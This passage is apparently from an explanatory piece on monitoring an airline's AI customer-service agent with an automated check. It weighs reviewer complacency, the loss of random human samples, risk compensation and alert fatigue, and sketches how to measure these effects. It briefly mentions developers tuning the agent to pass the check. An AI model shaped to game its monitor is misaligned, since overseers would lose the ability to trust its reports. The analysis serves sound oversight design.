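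The experiments also differ from the airline's situation. An earlier review by Wickens and Dixon, which Rein and colleagues set out to improve on, included only tasks in which people could see all the information the machine used. Those people could do the task unaided, so their performance could get worse if they relaxed. Nobody at the airline was reading the 49,352 unflagged conversations before it introduced the check, so complacency can't make that reading any worse. It could still affect reviewers who accept the check's reason for a flag without looking further, or managers who conclude from a week with few flags that the agent is safe.

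It could also affect the budget. Suppose the airline used to have staff read 100 random conversations a day and stops because the check now covers all 50,000. It loses its only way to discover failures that the check can't detect, and to notice if developers have tuned the agent to the check. That loss is easy to overlook because the sample caught only about one failure every two days, while the check catches 150 a day. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question. The random sample costs $200 a day, so the airline can easily afford to keep it alongside the flags.

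### When running the check does harm

If a check flags conversations no better than chance, or if nobody acts on its flags, the airline wastes what it spends running the check and reading the results. The check can do further harm only if it changes what people do.

An incomplete check may replace a better form of review. Suppose a small company's agent holds 100 conversations a day and fails in 0.5% of them. An employee reads them all and catches 80% of the failures. The company then installs the airline's check, and the employee reads only the flagged conversations, about one a day. The company now catches at most 60% of failures, so the share that escapes has at least doubled. But the change saves nearly $200 a day in reading and lets through only one extra failure every ten days. The company is therefore better off if a failure costs it $40, but worse off if a failure costs more than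 about $2,000, as bad medical advice easily could.

The airline may also take more risks because it has the check. Even if reviewers recognize every flagged failure in time, 40% of all failures still get through. Suppose the airline feels safe enough to let its agent handle more complicated refunds, and failures rise from 250 a day to more than 625. More than 250 a day will then get through, which is worse than running the more limited agent with no check. If reviewers recognize only 70% of the flagged failures, the airline is worse off once failures exceed about 430 a day, 1.7 times the original number.

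Finally, the check's alerts may distract staff from more important ones. Suppose the airline's payments team receives five genuine warnings a day from the bank and deals with 90% of them in time, or 4.5 a day. A new check then adds 50 urgent alerts a day, of which one is genuine. If the interruptions mean that the team deals with only 70% of genuine alerts in time, it will deal with 4.2 of the six each day, which is fewer than before the check was added.

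The airline can't detect any of these effects by measuring the check's sensitivity and precision, because the effects depend on how its staff behave. Hiding the flags for a random half of conversations would show how much harm the reviews prevent, but not whether staff had become less careful overall, since the same people handle both halves. To find that out, the airline would have to introduce the check for some teams before others and compare how many failures reached passengers, counting failures in random samples read by people who hadn't seen the check's verdicts.
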